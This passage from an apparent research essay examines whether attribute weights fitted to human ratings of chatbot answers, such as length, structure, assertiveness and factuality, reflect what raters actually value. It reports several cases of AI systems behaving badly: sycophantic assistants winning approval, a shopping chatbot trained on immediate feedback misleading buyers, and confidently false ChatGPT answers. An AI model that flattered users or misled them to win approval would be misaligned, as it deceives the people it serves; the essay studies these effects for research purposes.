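If length were the main feature people took as a sign of accuracy, those who care more about factuality should reward length more. In the earlier notation, the weight on such a cue is a·k + b, which rises with a, the rater's concern for accuracy. Chen and colleagues found a γ of −0.03 (standard error 0.36). This is some evidence that people didn't reward length mainly as a sign of factuality, but the test could have missed a modest effect. Most participants also rated factuality near the top of the scale, so there were few people who cared little about it to compare them with.

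### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants could mention length in the comments they wrote after each conversation. A program searched these comments for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail" and found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% had asked for longer ones.

People's requests for shorter or longer answers matched their ratings fairly well. Chen and colleagues scored each person by taking the share of their other conversations that contained a request for shorter answers and subtracting the share that contained a request for longer ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in this score lowered the weight on length by 0.78 points. An increase from 0 to 1 lowered it by 6.16 points, slightly more than the average weight of 5.56. Someone who asked for shorter answers every time would therefore be roughly indifferent to length or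 slightly prefer brevity, although almost nobody was that consistent.

The link remained when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so it did not depend on comments written after the ratings. Oddly, requests had no detectable link with ratings in the same conversation. People may ask for shorter answers mainly when all the answers they have just seen were long, and their ratings of only long answers would reveal little about their taste for brevity.

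The program missed about four in five requests, including indirect ones such as asking for more examples, and roughly a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. Such random errors usually make a link look weaker, but the researchers note that they could also have exaggerated it by chance. Still, the comments added information about the weight on length that people's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not. This makes sense, because someone who wants factual and helpful answers could want them either short or long.

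The reasons people gave for particular choices were less useful for identifying the features that influenced those choices. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was factual had usually also rated it as factual, but the reasons participants gave were only slightly related to how the chosen answer differed from the others in length or other measured features. Dana's reasons would fit this pattern too. The close match between reasons and ratings may be partly artificial, since participants gave both after choosing, on the same questionnaire and in similar words.

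### Why stated priorities and weights may differ

People may not know what influences their ratings. A proper test would compare each person's stated weights with their fitted ones, as Morris and colleagues did. Their participants made 100 choices each, but PRISM participants had only about six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of weights correlated at only about 0.02. Individual estimates this unreliable provide little evidence about self-insight.

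People may have lasting tastes despite the low correlation. In the researchers' simulations, so few conversations gave similarly low correlations even when people differed consistently. Using a statistical model, the researchers also found lasting differences in how much people rewarded length. The average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation was 0.17, on a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The data suggest that such people exist, but there is too little data to identify them reliably.

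Poor text measures are a more convincing explanation. Only two of the seven features, those for coherence and for mentioning other viewpoints, were clearly related to the perceptions they were meant to measure. If the count of numbers and names in an answer is almost unrelated to whether people find it factual, we shouldn't expect people who value factuality to prefer answers with more of them.

The measure based on other people's perceptions had the further advantage of averaging many ratings, which removes much of the noise. Some of its success may therefore come from greater reliability rather than from being closer to what people meant by words such as "factual". It also used only answers that participants had chosen as the best of the set, which may have made some chatbots look better than they were.

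Priorities can also depend on the question. Someone may want caution in medical advice and none in a short story, and a single slider can't express both. The ratings showed this kind of variation; for example, length mattered more for controversial topics. Alternatively, some people may have had no settled preference to report, as the next section discusses.

Stated priorities could also seem unrelated to the ratings if raters notice little of the difference in accuracy between answers, because their weight on accuracy, a·r, would then stay small. This could happen even if people knew their priorities perfectly and researchers measured correctness perfectly. If one person cares twice as much about accuracy as another (a = 4 and a = 2), but each notices only 5% of any difference, their weights would be 0.2 and 0.1. A study of this size could easily miss the difference between those weights.

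Testing this would require fact-checking a sample of the answers. If people who value factuality reward correct answers only when the facts are easy to check, missed errors probably explain the gap. If they don't reward correctness even then, their stated priority probably doesn't describe how they judge answers. Chen and colleagues propose a related experiment that would vary attributes and visible features independently and ask people about both before they rate anything.

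That experiment would also address a weakness in the existing evidence, which is observational. Longer answers in PRISM may have differed from shorter ones in ways the twelve features did not capture, so an answer wouldn't necessarily gain 5.56 from extra length alone. The models date from late 2023, and 12.9% of the answers stopped mid-sentence because of a length limit. Current models write much better answers, and people may judge them by different features.

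### Predicting choices from stated tastes

In PRISM, people's stated priorities didn't help predict which answers they preferred, as they should have if they described what people reward. A model that used the same weights for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers. Adding people's stated priorities changed this by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the method, and adding their written comments raised it by 0.13 points. Chen and colleagues gained 1.11 points by using a more flexible model with no personal information.

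In a study of fiction and poetry, readers' choices seemed far more informative than their stated tastes. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, asked 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then had them choose between 100 pairs of short passages. A model trained on a reader's own choices correctly predicted that reader's other choices 75.8% of the time. The best model that used stated tastes was correct about 62% of the time for readers whose other choices were in the training data.

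The comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers tested the first model repeatedly during training, on only about ten choices each time, and reported its best result, which luck can raise considerably. A simpler model, which they did not select in this way, predicted about 62% of choices from the reader's own record. Similarly, a language model was right 61.4% of the time whether it saw only a reader's survey answers or a profile based on 90 of the reader's choices.

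That doesn't prove that the survey answers were informative. In another test, a language model with no information about the readers predicted which passage most people would prefer, and it was right about two thirds of the time. Some of the 61.4% may therefore come from general knowledge of what people like. Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what matters in a short passage, that 60 readers may have been too few, or that stated tastes may conflict with actual choices.

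People's stated priorities for chatbots seem to last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, and 530 took part. When they reread what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made small edits.

These participants then compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers trained a second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. The fourth was given a written description of the user. For some participants this description covered only demographics, and for others it also summarised their stated preferences and past ratings.

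| Chatbot | Chosen as best first answer | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted for each person | 31.8% | About 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | About 355 characters |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | 262 characters |

The chatbot given a description of the user did worst, but its answers were also the shortest. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. If length alone caused that association, answers 44 characters shorter than the ordinary model's would have about 0.82 times the odds (1.57^(−0.44)). The actual figure was 0.80, so the description itself may have had little to do with the chatbot's poor result. By the same calculation, the two trained chatbots' longer answers would multiply their odds by about 1.25, compared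 with actual figures of 1.46 and 1.31.

The version that included stated preferences received an average rating of 59 out of 100, compared with 52 for the version with demographics alone and about 59 for the ordinary model. Knowing what users had said they wanted therefore didn't clearly help or harm the chatbot. A fairer test would give it the same information but keep its answers the same length as the others'.

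## When a weight counts as evidence of what people value

What people value often looks different in votes than in surveys, and researchers disagree about which to trust. Some hold that choices reveal values better than survey answers do, so a weight that predicts choices is good evidence of a value. Others think a weight mainly reflects the rating procedure. Still others accept a weight as evidence only if it passes certain tests, such as whether raters still choose the same way after learning that an answer is wrong.

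### The case for trusting choices

In one international survey about AI, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite that survey and test whether people like a truthful assistant when they use one. They gave GPT-5.4 mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it, such as whether to adopt a four-day week. Another 198 people got its feedback on their emails. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this version was right 81.9% of the time, versus 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model.

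Someone who trusts choices would conclude that the survey recorded people's ideals and the ratings recorded what they actually like. The PRISM comparison, in which stated priorities hardly helped predict ratings, fits this view. Such a person could also argue that it is unfair for researchers to dismiss every choice they disapprove of as a bias, because no evidence could then convince them that people like what they chose.

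Li and colleagues trained PrefPalette on Reddit votes rather than paid ratings because people vote without a researcher watching. The model picked the more popular of two comments 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o, which had no training on these votes. On comments from the month after the training data ended, PrefPalette's accuracy was 69.3%.

Li and colleagues also checked the weights against human judgement. Four trained annotators compared 100 pairs of comments from r/AskHistorians on each of three attributes. Their judgements of how stimulating the comments were, which the model treated as important in that subreddit, had a correlation of 0.10 with the votes. The correlations were −0.04 for security and −0.06 for power, both of which the model treated as unimportant.

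*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports a different kind of check, in which 50 people looked at pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and at possible reasons for preferring one of them. More than 70% of the time, they picked the reason that a language model had inferred. They picked "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time.

These checks support the weights less than they seem to. PrefPalette's accuracy was 83.7% without any attributes, so most of its accuracy comes from the text itself. With 100 pairs, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the difference between 0.10 and −0.06 could easily be chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attributes leave out factual correctness. Onlookers can find an inferred reason plausible even if it didn't influence the voter.

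Naveed and Fain's result can also be read another way, because their participants rated a conversation without seeing how often each version gave in to a false claim. Some participants may have disliked being contradicted, but others may have wanted accuracy and had no way to see it.

### The case that weights record the rating procedure

Votes on identical text give the clearest evidence that procedure matters. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two unnamed models. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which the visitor watched appear, or showed a stored one all at once. The 265 texts shown both ways won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the text less complete, and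 more often superficial or incorrect, when it appeared at once.

No attribute of the text can explain that difference. The difference could still distort an attribute's weight if delivery varied with the attribute, for instance if a company stored mostly short answers. The weight on length would then include some of the effect of watching an answer unfold. However, the speed at which an answer gradually appeared had no detectable effect on votes.

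Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings often don't express preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with PRISM participants who gave the same answer different scores on different occasions.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example, scored from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but the task demands an answer | A standard reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
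| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or the task | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be forming | An answer agreeing with a political opinion got 63 and 85 |

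Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and one case as a genuine preference. These shares describe inconsistent ratings, which made up about 20% of the 683 pairs of similar ratings in the study. Scores can also differ for a legitimate reason. PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side, so the same greeting may have scored 50 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a refusal.

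In PluriHarms, a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the raters' inconsistency did not average out.

This figure depends on an unusual measure of consistency. For each rater, the researchers compared the spread of their ratings on a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of an equally large random sample of their other ratings. The measure did not require anyone to rate the same prompt twice. A careful rater who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous therefore counts as inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy question a 90 counts as consistent. The measure could also explain part of the 13-point difference, because ratings near the top of the scale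 have little room to vary.

The verdicts came from a simulation that drew five raters at a time. According to the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Removing any group of raters is therefore likely to change some verdicts. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but it can't show that the excluded raters had no real opinions.

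*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters remember their own choices with a choice blindness experiment, in which the researcher secretly swaps what a person has chosen. Fifty people compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and chose one from each pair. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked and asked them to explain the choice. The raters objected in only 18 of 200 cases. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

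Raters did not notice 91% of the swaps, but many still seem to have kept their original reasons. In 34.5% of cases they described the answer they had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen, while in 21% they justified the swapped answer by its own content. (Most of the other explanations were too vague to classify.) Raters who forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked could still pick the same one again. Wu did not test this and names it as a subject for future work.

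Wu's other experiments show that weights inferred from a reward model may not reflect what people value. Wu randomly reversed half of the labels in HH-RLHF, which removed any information about people's preferences. A reward model trained on those labels still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Weights fitted to that model's choices would show a preference for length that no rater had expressed.

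### Stability over time

The simplest test of a weight is to have raters vote again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. These samples are small, and 58.6% is hard to distinguish from chance.

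We can estimate what this much inconsistency does to a weight. Suppose that a rater has a settled preference about every pair but votes against it 20% of the time, at random. Ignoring ties, two votes on the same pair then agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

which matches the result. Random reversals at this rate shrink small weights to about 60% of their true size, since 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, but leave their order unchanged.

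Unstable votes therefore don't necessarily make the weights misleading. The greater danger comes from raters who have no opinion and choose the longer answer, or the one with headings, to finish the task. Their votes add to the weight on whichever cue they use instead of canceling out.

A researcher should refit the weights on the second-round votes as well as count how many votes changed. If the weight on length disappears in the second round, it probably came from something temporary, such as tiredness or a recent instruction. If it stays the same, it reflects a lasting habit or taste.

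### Equivalent wording and display

A weight should also stay the same when only irrelevant details of the task change. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

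In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), the economists Goldin and Reck show how to learn about people's preferences from choices that depend on such details, which they call frames. They assume that a frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, and that people who choose the same way under both frames are revealing a preference.

The votes on compar:IA give a rough illustration, if we treat the voters and rival answers in the two conditions as comparable. A text won 29% of votes when it appeared at once and 57% when it appeared gradually. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 29% of voters would choose it either way, 43% would reject it either way, and 28% would choose it only when it appeared gradually. Of the 72% whose choice doesn't depend on the display, about 40% (29/72) prefer the text. We can't tell from the votes what the other 28% prefer, so the text's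 true support could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them like it, to 57%, if they all do.

### Counterfactual pairs

A weight can stay the same however the answers are displayed and still reflect another property that the preference model left out. Counterfactual pairs test whether the attribute itself affects the choice. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, structure passed this test but length partly failed it, because people mostly did not choose answers that a language model had only made longer.

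*Judging the Judges* (2026) used people's choices to decide whether language models preferred Markdown because of bias or because it was easier to read. Four of the five models almost always chose the Markdown version in 30 pairs, while two human readers chose a mixture, so the paper treats those four models' preference as bias. Two readers, one of them the first author, are too few to show what people in general find readable. Even if both had always chosen Markdown, we wouldn't know whether they found it easier to read or were impressed by its tidy appearance.

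### Why consistency is not enough

A shortcut can pass all these tests. Someone who always takes a firm tone as a sign of accuracy will choose "Exactly twelve minutes" today and next week, whether the answer appears gradually or all at once. In a counterfactual pair that varies only the tone, they will choose the firmer version. The weight on assertiveness would then be stable, robust and causal, even though the rater wanted only the right answer.

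Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a similar limit. Two raters will both look reliable if one consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They suggest interviewing raters and checking whether different groups interpret the same question differently. Those methods help when a word is ambiguous, but they may not help when a rater understands what "accurate" means and misjudges whether a response is accurate.

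Selecting raters for consistency could strengthen a shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent, while one who tries to work out which of two medical answers is right may waver. Dropping inconsistent raters would then remove the rater trying to judge accuracy and raise the weight on length. Goldin and Reck's assumption has the same weakness, because it treats any choice that stays the same when the frame changes as a preference, even if the choice is a consistent mistake.

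### Telling raters about the error

Telling raters about an error shows which of them missed it and which don't mind it, because only those who missed it will change their votes.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this test with a shopping chatbot. They used a language model's judgements to train two versions, one on judgements made straight after the conversation and the other on judgements that took into account whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. They then gave 200 people a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had them question one of the two chatbots before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement.

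| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regretted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgements made with the outcome known | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings did not distinguish a chatbot that often misled people from one that mostly didn't. Participants evidently minded the false claims but had not noticed them at first. However, the researchers had assigned the requirement, so participants had little room to be indifferent to it. Someone buying a television at home might decide that a lower resolution was fine.

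In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events. They explained that one answer in each pair contained false information and the other included an admission that ChatGPT might not know. Participants preferred the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices, and in 68.25% of choices in a follow-up where they also had to say whether a sentence in the chosen answer was true. Most of those who chose the false answer in the follow-up judged the sentence correctly, so they probably understood that the answer was false and seemed not to mind. Participants nevertheless said that accurate answers mattered more to them than confident but inaccurate ones.

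The result suggests that correcting raters' beliefs would do little to reduce the weight on assertiveness, but there are reasons for caution. Participants earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and had no use for the answers. The alternative gave no information, so they may have preferred the false answer for its detail or style. The paper's breakdown by gender also lists the 247 votes for the false answer as votes for the honest one. This is probably a labelling error, since the follow-up produced nearly the same split in the stated direction.

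Another pair of experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues suggests that raters care more about the truth when they need it. Participants chose between an ordinary answer and a version that underlined true statements and crossed out false ones. Only 39.9% preferred the marked version, which some found less attractive. The share was 49% when participants had to judge one of the statements afterwards and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

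Some raters will reject the correction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a person who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. This person may care a lot about the truth, so a rater who keeps the same vote after a correction isn't necessarily indifferent to accuracy. Researchers should ask raters whether they believe the correction, and separately analyse those who don't. The same study fact-checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in only 12 of the responses, so many ordinary conversations may contain no factual error to disclose.

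The test also needs a control group that votes again without new information, because some people change their minds anyway. Researchers can fit the weights to each round separately. If raters had missed the errors, the weight on accuracy should rise and the weight on assertiveness should fall, both by more than in the control group. If they didn't mind the errors, both weights should stay roughly the same.

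### Raters with better information

Researchers could instead help raters judge accuracy from the start. The most direct way is to give them references. When nine people had references in an earlier experiment, an answer's wording hardly affected how well they recognised correct answers. However, references are only available for questions that someone has already answered.

Showing raters evidence without a verdict also helps. Jain and colleagues gave raters an AI fact-checker's search results and quotations for difficult sentences. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had judged incorrectly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but misled raters where it was wrong. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts had no clear effect in either case.

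This matters for the disclosure test, because a rater who just obeys a label saying "false" reveals little about their own values. With quotations, the rater has to draw the conclusion. Combining several people's judgements also helps. In a later round with the same kind of evidence, individuals judged 75.1% of these difficult sentences correctly, while the majority vote was correct on 84.5%.

Expert raters miss fewer errors, but they don't necessarily give style less weight. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers' judgements of accuracy gave short answers with several major factual errors an Elo rating of 955 and short correct answers 963. At that difference, the correct answers would be expected to win about 51% of comparisons. Experts were good but not perfect at spotting the errors, yet they favoured longer answers more strongly than the crowd did when judging helpfulness.

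Extra time doesn't necessarily reduce raters' preference for longer answers. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study chose the longer document more often in their slower evaluations. Careful readers may find useful material in longer answers, or they may also use length as a shortcut.

Better information improved judgements of accuracy in these experiments, by anything from a few points to a great deal. But none of the experiments fitted attribute weights with and without that information, so we don't know how much it would change the weights.

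### What counts as an informed preference

The idea behind the disclosure test goes back at least to 1977, when the economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences appear in behaviour, while true preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this account, the person who votes for "Exactly twelve minutes" has a manifest preference for the wrong answer and probably a true preference for the right one.

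Nobody can observe a choice made with all the relevant facts, so Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), try to stay closer to actual choices. They describe each choice by the options and the conditions in which the person chose, such as the order of the options. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If a rater picks the firm answer before learning the facts and the hedged answer afterwards, the choices conflict and neither answer counts as better. If there is independent evidence that the rater misunderstood the options when making the first choice, an analyst may discard that choice and keep only the choice of the hedged answer.

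Critics object that this lets the analyst decide the outcome by choosing which facts are relevant, what counts as careful reasoning and which choices to discard. A company that wants its assistant to refuse more requests could tell raters about possible harms until they vote for refusals, then call the result their informed preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), criticise the assumption that everyone has an inner rational agent whose coherent preferences are distorted by psychological mistakes. If a person has no settled preference, removing the mistakes will not uncover one. Harsanyi went beyond correcting mistakes and excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, which a well-informed person might still have.

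The objection is strong where the supposed mistake is a matter of judgement. It is weaker against the correction about sunlight, because the voter's own question makes the travel time relevant. Researchers can limit their influence by choosing the facts before they see any votes and including facts that favour either answer. They can also let raters vote again instead of predicting how they would vote. They should publish the weights from before and after the raters learn the facts. These steps don't make the choice of facts neutral, but they let readers see what the raters learned and disagree with the selection.

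### Tastes that survive reflection

A weight on style can also reflect a considered preference. A cook with messy hands who knows that ovens vary may want "Bake for 40 minutes" without a reminder. Someone reading on a phone may want a short answer, and someone comparing four insurance policies may want a table. These people want firmness, brevity or structure itself, not as a stand-in for some other quality, so setting the weights on such attributes to zero would ignore what they want.

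Tone can matter in the same way. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They apparently wanted to feel understood and did not mistake that feeling for better advice.

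That is better evidence of a taste than a quick vote between two texts, because the participants had tried the alternatives. It is still incomplete, because the researchers found that such an AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time, which a short conversation could not reveal. A further test would be to tell people about this finding and let them choose again. Some would probably still choose the sycophantic AI, and their choice would then be stronger evidence of what they value.

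### How to report a weight

Without such tests, a report should stay with the prediction. For the factuality weight of 0.187 that Go and colleagues found, it could say:

From 20,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, we estimate that an answer had a 55% chance of being preferred when GPT-3.5 scored it one standard deviation higher on factuality than the other answer and equally on the other thirteen attributes. Raters used their own idea of helpfulness, and we do not know which factual errors they noticed.

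With the tests, a report can say more. For an imaginary study of assertiveness, it might read:

When paid raters compared answers to factual questions, assertiveness had a weight of 0.40. After they saw evidence of which answers were correct, the weight fell to 0.10 and was still 0.10 two weeks later. The weight did not change in a control group that voted again without the evidence. These raters slightly prefer assertive wording on such questions, but most of the original weight came from their treating assertiveness as a sign of accuracy.
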